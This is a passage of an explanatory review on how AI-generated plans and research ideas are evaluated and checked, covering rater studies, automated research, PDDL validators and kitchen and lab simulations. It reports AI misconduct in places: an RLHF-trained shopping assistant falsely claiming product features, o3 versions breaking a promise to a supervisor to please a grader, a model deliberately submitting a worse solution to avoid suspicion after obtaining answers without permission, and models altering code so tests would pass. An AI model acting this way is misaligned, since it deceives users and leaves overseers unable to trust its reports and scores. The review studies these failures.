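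The critics are more convincing about the word "standard". A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the text that determines them, and even an evaluator with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation. The critique does less to weaken the narrower claim that training against a rater who can't check the facts produces convincing errors. Many raters of plans can't check the facts. The graders in Goel's study, for instance, had no information about a software provider's call limits.

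In their critique, Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific reward or the training on programs. The programming task had a smaller flaw, in that the model lost the end of the problem description in about a third of cases. The use of two simple tests as the reward was deliberate.

### Evidence from later models

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant that could see product features while the customer saw only prices. The assistant was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, tested before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant could see that the cheapest product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF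 and 84.5% after.

This time the model often had the facts it needed. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that training had changed its claims much more than its ability to identify true statements. But the model was still small, and the customers could not check the features.

Deployed products have had related problems. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

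The best recent evidence from a large model concerns automatic graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developer wants or what it has learned that its grader rewards. These usually coincide, so the researchers separated them:

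1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to either break the promise or fail the task.

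The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if they said the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. In 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also matched the grader's preferences more on average, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tests.

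This result comes from one training run, and the versions tested were not the released product. Training on the documents may also have had side effects, since both sets lowered the early version's rate of broken promises. The result still matters for anyone who relies on a grader, because a model that follows its grader will behave well on what the grader checks but has less incentive to get the rest right.

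Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of this in newer models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its output to match. A version of Claude Mythos that had obtained the answers to a task without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show that large models can tailor their work to a checker, but not how often people approve the resulting errors. Nobody seems to have repeated Wen's timed test with a current model.

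One possible remedy is to ask for approval later. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judged an assistant's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Training on these judgments served users better than training on immediate reactions, and users remained satisfied. The tests involved fairly simple consultations. Most action plans have many stages, and the paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for such processes.

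## Research ideas rated first and carried out afterwards

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid other researchers to carry out research proposals that experts had already rated on paper, then had experts rate the finished projects. Some of the proposals came from people and some from a language model. Because they observed real consequences, which *RLHS* had simulated, they could compare experts' predictions with what happened. Goel and colleagues could not make this comparison.

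### The ratings on paper

The proposals came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). They asked 49 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, to write one proposal each. All the proposals were about prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. The experts chose from seven topics, including factuality, safety and math, and spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals.

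For each expert's proposal, a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated another on the same topic. The system retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and removed duplicates, leaving about 200. It then ranked those by having the model compare them in pairs. For a third set of proposals, one of the researchers chose the best of the system's ideas by hand.

Every proposal followed the same template, which included a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model rewrote them all in one style to hide who had written them. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each, and scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

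The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 on average compared with 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 compared with 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Feasibility scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with overall scores, compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement. Feasibility scores varied about as much as novelty scores, so the reviewers apparently saw differences in feasibility but gave them little weight in their overall scores.

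The reviewers also agreed with each other very little. Si and colleagues split them into halves and checked how often both halves sorted the best and worst quarter of the ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Forty-three finished projects

In the execution study, 66 researchers started work and 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a human or an AI had written it. They had three months to produce working code and a paper of at least four pages. They spent 103 hours on average and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus.

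The researchers could not substantially change the proposed method. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, measures of success and baselines (existing methods that a new method has to beat), but they had to report each change for the team to check. They made about three changes per project. One idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent much of the method. The team stopped that project and excluded it, so the results leave out the plan that failed most completely.

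Next, 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after execution | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
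| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness score before execution reflected how well reviewers expected the method to work, and the score afterwards reflected how well it had worked in the experiments. The reviewers' expectations were about right on average for the human ideas but almost two points too high for the AI ideas. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures.

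The study does not establish that the AI ideas turned out worse than the human ones. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. Si and colleagues also ran the test with each review as a data point, which made the differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score significant. But four or five people reviewed each project, and their reviews all depend on the same experiments, so the 181 reviews provide much less evidence than 181 independent ones would.

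Neither group did well. On the effectiveness scale, a 3 means the method roughly matched the baselines, and a 5 means mixed results with small gains. On the overall scale, a 3 is a clear rejection from a major AI conference, and a 4 is "Ok but not good enough".

### How much of the fall was luck

The AI ideas that researchers carried out had unusually high scores beforehand. Among all the proposals in the rating study, the AI ideas scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness. Among the 43 proposals that researchers finished, the gap was almost 1.2 points. Ideas were assigned at random, so the larger gap was probably due to chance, though the researchers who dropped out may also have shifted the averages.

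A score that is high partly by luck tends to fall when someone else rates the same thing. If the AI ideas had started with their usual lead of 0.4 to 0.5 points and the final scores had been the same, the human ideas would have gained about 1.1 points on them instead of 1.8. That is still a large change, but a study of 43 projects might have been too small to detect it reliably.

The two groups of reviewers also used different forms. The form for finished projects included a score for technical soundness and instructions to judge the paper as a short conference submission. This may be why the overall score fell by 0.63 points even for human ideas, while their other scores barely changed. Comparing the score changes for human and AI ideas removes the effect of the new form if it affected both equally.

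The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Changes in novelty scores had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in overall scores, so disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else about a project. A finished paper may also make it easier to recognize that a method resembles existing work.

### What reviewers missed on paper

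Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and then judged how interesting a success would be. One reviewer found the outcome of an AI-generated idea for reducing social bias through analogies "pretty hard to predict", but thought that successful experiments would make it a solid paper. After execution, the idea's average overall score was 4.0. Another AI-generated idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, was hardly better than simply prompting the model to be empathetic. No reviewer could have been sure of that beforehand, although comparing the method with such a prompt is an obvious test.

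Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Reviewers of finished projects discussed experimental design, the choice of baselines and the resources required much more often than reviewers of proposals, who seldom mentioned them. One reviewer of a finished project criticized it for not using the same measures as earlier work, another criticized a project for comparing its method with only the simplest baselines, and a third objected that a method needed too much computing power.

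Experts can notice such problems when they read a proposal. In the rating study, one reviewer objected to a plan to retrain BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, because it would take too many processors. Others pointed out datasets that were too easy or did not fit the question. But these objections depended on who reviewed the proposal, and the weak link between feasibility and overall scores suggests that they often lowered an idea's overall score only slightly.

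Several unsound details came to light only when someone tried to use them:

- Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting called for a dataset of ethical dilemmas that does not exist.
- Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting called for two real datasets that lack the social information the experiment needed.
- Entropy-Guided Prompt Mutation included a baseline that requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

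A reader could have found each of these errors by looking up the dataset or the documentation, in far less time than it takes to run a project. The researchers dropped the unusable parts, so the scores after execution are for repaired plans. Some of the plans would have failed if someone had followed them as written.

### The native speakers

Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting also proposed having native speakers of several languages and experts on their cultures rate the model's answers. This plan was one of the main reasons the written proposal scored high on excitement, and one reviewer wrote that the analysis "could be a major contribution of this work". But human rating was too expensive and slow, so the researcher who carried out the idea used a language-model grader instead. A reviewer of the finished project then complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the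 answers had improved.

Six of the 24 AI ideas had a human evaluation removed in this way, but none of the 19 human ideas did. Both the experts and the AI system were told to propose projects that could be finished within three months, and the experts kept to that limit better. Adding a large human study to a written plan makes it look more rigorous and takes little effort.

The missing human evaluations may have been the AI ideas' best feature, but they explain very little of the overall fall in scores, even if they mattered for individual projects. Si and colleagues checked this by leaving out the six ideas affected. The remaining AI ideas fell by 1.92 points on effectiveness, compared with 1.88 for all 24, and the results for the other measures were similarly close.

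### Predicting results without running the experiment

Early scores barely predicted later ones for either group. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. AI ideas that reviewers had rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32, but with only 24 ideas that could be chance. Part of the problem is noise, because each proposal had only two to four reviews and reviewers disagreed with each other.

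Better predictions would be valuable because carrying out ideas is expensive. At the study's rates of pay, carrying out one idea and reviewing the result cost about $2,900, excluding computing, while reviewing the written idea cost about $60.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested prediction more directly by asking experts and language models which of two methods from published papers had performed better. Five experts considered each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right for 22, about the same as chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for retrieving papers, was right for 29 of the 45, and for 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance.

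The trained model also predicted the results of 33 comparisons from the execution study, each between a new idea and its baseline, and got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve. Always predicting that the baseline wins might also do as well as the model, since most new ideas don't beat their baselines. The model's better performance on published methods may therefore not carry over to new ideas.

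Asking an ordinary language model whether a proposal is sound is even less promising. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false approval rate of 74% for 12 leading models. Stricter instructions lowered this rate but also made the models reject many more good proposals.

### Newer models and other kinds of research

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and current models may plan experiments much better. The evidence on newer models comes mostly from proposals that nobody has carried out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reviewers compare proposals from six models with papers published in 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 20 points lower than the papers on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation. These reviewers were more skeptical than those in 2024, perhaps because they recognized 86% of the proposals as AI-written.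 Published papers are also stronger competition than the human ideas in the earlier study. Of the 49 experts who wrote those ideas, 37 came up with theirs on the spot, and the 49 experts on average placed their idea at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The study was also restricted to prompting research, so it can't show whether the result holds in other fields. Prompting experiments need little equipment, and their details are easy to change along the way. Unsound details could do more damage in research that depends on building a machine or collecting data for a year, because they would be harder to fix. But an AI system might also propose better ideas in a field where the literature gives clearer guidance.

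### Letting the AI run its own ideas

Computers can carry out some research without human labor. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which language models propose ideas, turn them into code and learn from the results. It had two tasks. One was to improve the way a small model trains on math problems, starting from a common algorithm called GRPO. The other was to speed up the training of a small text model, starting from a public program called nanoGPT. Each idea goes through the same steps:

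1. A model reads the existing program and describes a possible improvement in words.
2. A coding model writes ten versions of the necessary changes and revises those that do not fit the program. The system keeps the first version that fits.
3. A scheduler finds free processors and runs the experiment.
4. The system records the score, or a failure if the code crashes, and returns the result to the model that proposes ideas.

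Most ideas from the strongest models ran when coded. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own ideas, 84% of those for the math task and 90% of those for the text task gave a valid result. When GPT-5 coded the same ideas, only 42% and 78% did. A failed run is weak evidence against a plan because the plan may have been carried out badly. This was less of a problem in the execution study with human researchers. Its reviewers also scored how faithfully each project followed the original idea, and the two groups scored almost the same.

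An experiment can also run successfully and still give misleading results. In 2024, Si and colleagues tried a coding agent whose programs ran but often skipped or altered steps of the proposed method. While developing the 2026 system, the team found that the AI models several times changed the text model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the code that measures performance. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, argue for a separate audit of whether an experiment tests its intended claim, because working code and plausible numbers do not show that it does.

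### What the experiments showed about the ideas

The typical idea lowered performance on both the math and text tasks. On the math task, ideas that changed the algorithm rather than just its settings reached an average accuracy of 44.5% to 46.5%, depending on the model, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified program. One plausible idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to find the words that had contributed most to a correct answer and strengthen what the model learned from them, but this reduced accuracy to 45.2%. Another of its ideas, adjusting the difficulty of the problems to the model's recent performance, reached 64.0% when combined with settings that had already worked well.

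A low average matters less when a system can test hundreds of ideas and keep the best. In each round of the search, the model received results from earlier rounds and wrote new ideas, some that combined the strengths of the successful ones and others that were deliberately different. The table compares the best results after ten rounds with the original programs and with the best human results.

| Task | Original program | Best result of the search | Best human result |
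|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on math problems (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the text model (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for math came from students who were assigned the same task in a Stanford course. The human result for training time came from a public competition in which people improved on each other's work. The search's lead over the best student is too small to mean much, especially since the system chose its winner from 500 ideas using the same problems that produced the final score. Si and colleagues did not test whether the improvements hold for larger models or other data.

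With GPT-5 on the text task, three rounds of search with feedback found better ideas than generating the same number of ideas without showing the model any results. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. The winning math method was simpler than most of the proposals. It was the original algorithm with two parts removed and its settings carefully tuned, so a reviewer looking for novelty would probably have given it a low score.

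This approach depends on experiments that need few resources. Each idea for the text task used eight processors for 25 minutes, so 800 ideas took about 2,700 processor-hours. *AIM* (2026), which describes another system for automated research, assumes that running every plausible idea usually takes too many resources, so some selection on paper is still necessary. But in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, researchers who had written related papers and four language-model reviewers helped choose four ideas for AI agents to carry out, and three failed during implementation.

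### Training on results instead of ratings

Si and colleagues also used the experimental results as a reward for training Qwen3-30B, the same open-weight model that Goel and colleagues had trained with rubrics. Ideas whose code failed received a reward of zero. On the math task, the average score, including these zeros, rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. The best idea in each round did not improve, which matters because in research one excellent idea is usually worth more than many mediocre ones.

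The model had learned to propose ideas that were easy to run. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. On the text task, the number of ideas that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 in the first round to 119 of 128 by round 68. The two changes were replacing one standard component with another and averaging several saved versions of the model.

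In Goel's study, rubric rewards had the opposite effect and made the plans more complicated. When execution is the reward, each added element is another chance for the code to fail. Language models' ideas also cover a narrow range before any such training. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that 47% to 64% of ideas from nine models set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in published papers.

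The team tried to counteract the narrowing by showing the model its earlier attempts, rewarding longer output and penalizing ideas that resembled each other. None produced a clear gain in the first rounds, so the team stopped those runs early.

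## Planning problems that software can check step by step

Si and colleagues' automated search had to run an experiment to find out whether an idea worked. A validator can check a plan for stacking blocks or delivering packages much faster, usually in under a second. The result is only as reliable as the formal description of the situation, which a person or a language model has to write.

### States, actions and a goal

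In formal planning, a *state* is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. An *action* has *preconditions*, which must be true before the action can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold just before it happens and the goal holds after the last action.

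The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose a yellow block sits on a red block, and a blue block stands beside them on the table. The goal is to have the red block on the blue one and the blue block on the yellow one. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it.

Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A *domain file* contains the rules, including the available actions. A *task file* lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In PDDL, the rule for picking up a block looks like this:

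```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (clear ?b) (on-table ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (hand-empty))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))
```

The placeholder ?b stands for any block. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

### A plan that fails at step 5

The plan below frees the red block and then achieves the two parts of the goal in the order given.

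| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from red | Yellow is on red; yellow is clear; the hand is empty | Yes |
| 2. Put yellow on the table | The hand is holding yellow | Yes |
| 3. Pick up red | Red is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | Yes |
| 4. Stack red on blue | The hand is holding red; blue is clear | Yes |
| 5. Pick up blue | Blue is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | No, because red is on blue |
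| 6. Stack blue on yellow | The hand is holding blue; yellow is clear | Not reached |

Each step looks reasonable by itself, but step 5 depends on a condition that is no longer true after step 4. The same six actions work if the hand stacks blue on yellow before stacking red on blue.

VAL, a validator that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004, finds the error by much the same method as the table shows. It reads the two files and the plan, and updates the list of facts after each action. Here it would report that step 5 fails because the blue block is not clear. If every step had succeeded, it would then have checked whether the goal was met.

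Checking a plan takes much less work than finding one, as with a sudoku. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in almost 59 million, but checking a six-step plan takes six rounds of looking up facts in either case.

### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) used VAL to test whether language models could write valid plans. The problems involved stacking three to five blocks (Blocksworld) or delivering packages by truck and airplane. GPT-4, the best model tested, wrote a valid plan about 12% of the time on average. It solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems written in plain English, while 39 of 50 people (78%) solved the one they were given.

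The 12% average includes a disguised Blocksworld that keeps the rules but changes the names, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The new names don't affect a classical planner, which searches for a plan using only the formal rules. But without a worked example, GPT-4 produced 210 valid plans out of 600 with the original names and one with the new names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning about the rules.

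A more lenient check of the Blocksworld plans ignored all preconditions and all effects that make a fact false. About 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal. These plans were missing an action needed to produce part of the goal, so reordering their actions would not have fixed them.

GPT-4's plans were more useful as a starting point. LPG, a classical planner that repairs flaws in a draft plan, needed an average of 8.9 search steps to fix GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. The repaired plans were longer, at 10.8 actions instead of 8.5. On the disguised version of Blocksworld, starting from GPT-4's drafts did not reduce the number of search steps.

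In another experiment, the researchers sent VAL's error reports back to GPT-4, which could revise each plan up to 15 times. They used 50 problems of each type that GPT-4 had previously failed to solve. With the reports, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems, 70% of the delivery problems and 10% of the disguised ones. The researchers report no comparison in which GPT-4 learned only that its plan was wrong, so it's unclear how much the details in VAL's reports helped.

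People can check small plans fairly well too. Of 48 people who saw GPT-4's suggestions while solving a Blocksworld problem, three accepted a wrong one. Based on GPT-4's success rate, about 32 of the suggestions were probably wrong, so people accepted roughly 9% of the wrong ones. But people who saw suggestions were not significantly more accurate or faster than people who worked alone.

### Models propose and checkers decide

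Subbarao Kambhampati, who took part in the study, has since argued for a general approach called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, sound checkers test it, and the errors they find go back to the model until a plan passes or the attempts run out. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) describes this as wrapping calls to a language model with formal verifiers. ChemCrow's loop with IBM's robotic platform was similar.

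Language models contain information about a vast range of actions and their usual consequences, but in 2023 they were bad at combining actions without conflicts. Kambhampati's group also found that models were no better at verifying plans than at writing them, so a second language model could not replace the checker. A sound checker rejects every plan that breaks the formal rules, though the quality of the proposals affects how long the loop takes.

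One objection to checking a language model's plans with a tool like VAL is that the tool needs a complete domain file, and anyone who has one can run a classical planner instead. The objection was strong in 2023, since LPG could solve the test problems without GPT-4's help. Pairing a language model with a checker makes more sense if classical planners are too slow for a problem, or if the checker covers only some of what matters and the language model has some information about the rest.

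The loop also can't establish that a problem has no solution, because however many plans VAL rejects, the next one might still work. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, found that all the open-weight models tested had trouble recognizing unsolvable problems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, report a related weakness in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly better at judging whether a goal is reachable. A validator helps mostly with judging actions, which was already improving.

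### Where models stand now

By early 2025, the best models could solve many standard planning problems. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions, and the best two solved 63.4%. The models may have seen some of these problems in training.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reduced that risk in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* by generating 360 new tasks in eight domains. The tasks were also much harder than those of 2023, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models could not use tools, and VAL checked their plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table includes a 2026 model that the researchers added in an update.

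| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (widely used classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date for problems of this kind. Familiar names are also a much weaker explanation for their success than before, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were random. Its reasoning shows that it recognized Blocksworld and three other domains by their structure, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognized, random names reduced its total by only seven tasks.

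GPT-5 also produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps. If errors were independent, each step would have to be right about 99.96% of the time for a plan that long to have an even chance of being valid. The plan solved an elevator problem, where the same few actions repeat, so errors were probably far from independent.

Names still matter when a model has fewer tokens for reasoning. With a model's output limited to 2,048 tokens, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on tasks with random names.

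Classical planners still have some advantages over language models. At least one of the three that Corrêa and colleagues tested beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the eight domains, so a different mix of tasks could have reversed the overall result. These planners also run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialized chips. Classical planners are still clearly ahead at finding the shortest possible plan, which this test did not require.

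The evidence still supports checking AI-generated plans, but it gives less support to pessimism about models' ability to plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. Newer models probably fail less often, but VAL takes so little compute that even a small failure rate justifies using it.

### A valid plan for the wrong problem

VAL can approve a bad plan if either file is wrong. If the task file for the block problem leaves out the requirement that blue be on yellow, which is half of the goal, the first four steps of the failed plan become a valid plan. If the domain file leaves out the precondition that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up, all six steps pass, and VAL approves the plan it rejected before. Both faulty files parse without an error message.

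Whether that second approval is a mistake depends on the real robot. A robot with a steady hand could lift the blue block with the red one on top and set both on the yellow block, which would achieve the goal. VAL can't determine whether the real robot can do this, because it only compares the plan with the files.

PDDL takes expertise to write, so researchers are testing whether language models can translate ordinary descriptions into it. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, presented one such test at a workshop of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. The models received a correct domain file and an English description, and had to write the task file. The system accepted a file if it passed all of these checks:

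- It parsed and was consistent with the domain file.
- A classical planner could solve it, and VAL confirmed the plan.
- A language-model critic judged that it matched the English description.

A model had up to three attempts. The researchers then compared its final file with a reference file, ignoring differences in object names. The table shows the results for problems that involve time or numbers, such as fuel levels.

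| Model | Files accepted | Files matching the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 with a worked example | 97% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a worked example | 100% | 22% |

The low match rates may overstate the number of wrong files, because one problem can have several correct descriptions. For some simpler domains, a more sophisticated test can tell whether two files are equivalent. In one set of 60 such problems, 14 of Opus 4.7's files did not match the reference, but all 14 were equivalent to it. On the same set, the system accepted all 59 of GPT-5.5's completed files, including four that were not equivalent to the reference. No such test was available for the problems with time and numbers, so the error rate there is unknown. Rosa and colleagues found faults including missing starting values and a missing or incorrect quantity to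 minimize.

Of these checks, only the critic compares the file with the English description, and it was unreliable. The researchers judged 24 files by hand, and the critic's verdict matched theirs on 13. It accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. Its feedback may also have made some files worse. In one set of simpler problems, GPT-4.1 mini's files matched the reference 66.7% of the time on the first attempt but 56.7% after the repairs.

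Writing the domain file is harder because the model has to work out the rules. For *ALPSBench*, another paper from the workshop, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 new domains by hand so that models could not have memorized them. They counted a model's version as equivalent if plans made under its rules were valid under the true rules, and vice versa. Most of the files parsed, but the best result was 5 equivalent domains out of the 16 tested this way. The descriptions used for that result gave only the name of each action and the objects it involves, so some of the mismatches probably reflect missing information. The strongest models tested were also fairly small or from 2025.

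In the hardest domains, the most common fault was that the model's rules allowed too much, often because preconditions were missing, as with the omitted rule about clear blocks. A third workshop paper, *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2026), found a similar weakness in about 100 other domains. After up to three rounds of correction, 87% to 93% of the files parsed, depending on the method, but accuracy was only 57 to 64 out of 100 for preconditions, compared with 61 to 70 for effects. This is probably because descriptions usually cover what an action does but omit many of its preconditions.

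Missing conditions are also harder to notice than added ones. *ALPSBench* tested whether nine models could tell if an action's definition contained an error. They were right 83% of the time when the possible error was an added condition or effect, and 70.5% of the time when it was a missing one. In the test of AI peer review, the errors that every system missed were also deletions.

### Hidden effects in a kitchen

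Someone who cuts raw chicken and then slices salad vegetables on the same unwashed board can complete every step, but the salad is unsafe to eat. If the formal rules don't cover contamination, a validator will approve the plan. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a simulated kitchen that tracks effects like this, with 77 actions and 262 objects taken from online recipes. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions, and the researchers corrected them.

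The simulator checks a plan in two phases. It first runs the plan one step at a time and records *immediate failures*, such as reaching for an egg while already holding a bowl. During this phase it also updates hidden facts, such as whether raw meat has contaminated a cutting board and whether the board has contaminated what touched it next. After the last step, it looks for *latent failures*, which are problems that did not stop any step, such as contaminated food or a stove left on. Some latent failures can still be fixed, for example by adding forgotten salt to a soup, but others, such as bacteria in a salad, are irreversible.

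Six models planned 100 recipes, given the full list of objects and actions with their preconditions and effects. The table shows how many of the 100 plans from the three strongest models had each kind of failure. A plan can have more than one kind of failure.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
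| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |

The best model therefore wrote only 17 error-free plans. The other three models, all open-weight, wrote at most one each. Lu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 translate the 100 recipes into PDDL for a classical planner, but this produced no plans.

Feedback after each step reduced only immediate failures. When GPT-5.4 received the result of every action and could revise its plan, immediate failures fell from an average of 1.75 per plan to 0.06. Latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and error-free plans fell from 13 to 10. The feedback didn't warn about latent failures, and the extra actions to recover from errors created more chances for contamination. A propose-and-check loop can therefore make a plan worse in ways that its checker doesn't cover.

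Telling the models what to look for worked better. In one version, the model had to predict each action's effects and check for hazards before writing the action down. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 wrote 54 error-free plans and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 52. But both models were also set to reason more than in the original test, so the instructions may not account for all of the improvement. For GPT-5.4, the hazard checks alone halved latent failures, while the instructions to track the state did not reduce them on their own.

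A simpler method was to have the model review its finished plan against a checklist that included food safety and switching off appliances. This left latent failures in 14 of GPT-5.4's plans and 16 of Opus 4.6's, slightly fewer than the step-by-step method (17 and 20). The original instructions had not mentioned food safety, so some of the original failures may have occurred because the models did not know what counted as an error.

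Someone also had to decide what the simulator counts as an error. For example, it treats eggs as dirty until the cook washes them, so a plan can fail for leaving out a step that many people skip at home.

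## Laboratory protocols: finding the wrong step before the experiment

A laboratory protocol lists the operations of an experiment in order, with the materials, amounts, temperatures and times for each. An error in a protocol, like the contaminated cutting board in SIMMER's kitchen, often doesn't stop anyone from finishing. Someone can keep cells at the wrong temperature, carry out every later step correctly, and learn days afterward that the experiment has failed, without learning which step caused the failure.

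### Four kinds of error

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, planted four kinds of error in published biology protocols:

- *Replacement*: "incubate at 37 °C" becomes "incubate at 4 °C".
- *Deletion*: the step that stops a labeling reaction disappears, and the protocol goes straight on to washing the cells.
- *Inconsistency*: an early step prepares one number of samples, and a later step uses reagents for a different number.
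- *Ambiguity*: "add 500 microliters" of a named salt solution becomes "add an appropriate amount of buffer".

All four are easy to miss. Many protocols call for 37 °C (body temperature) or 4 °C (refrigerator temperature), so neither looks odd. The steps around a deletion are all correct. To notice an inconsistency, the reader has to remember the first number when they reach the second.

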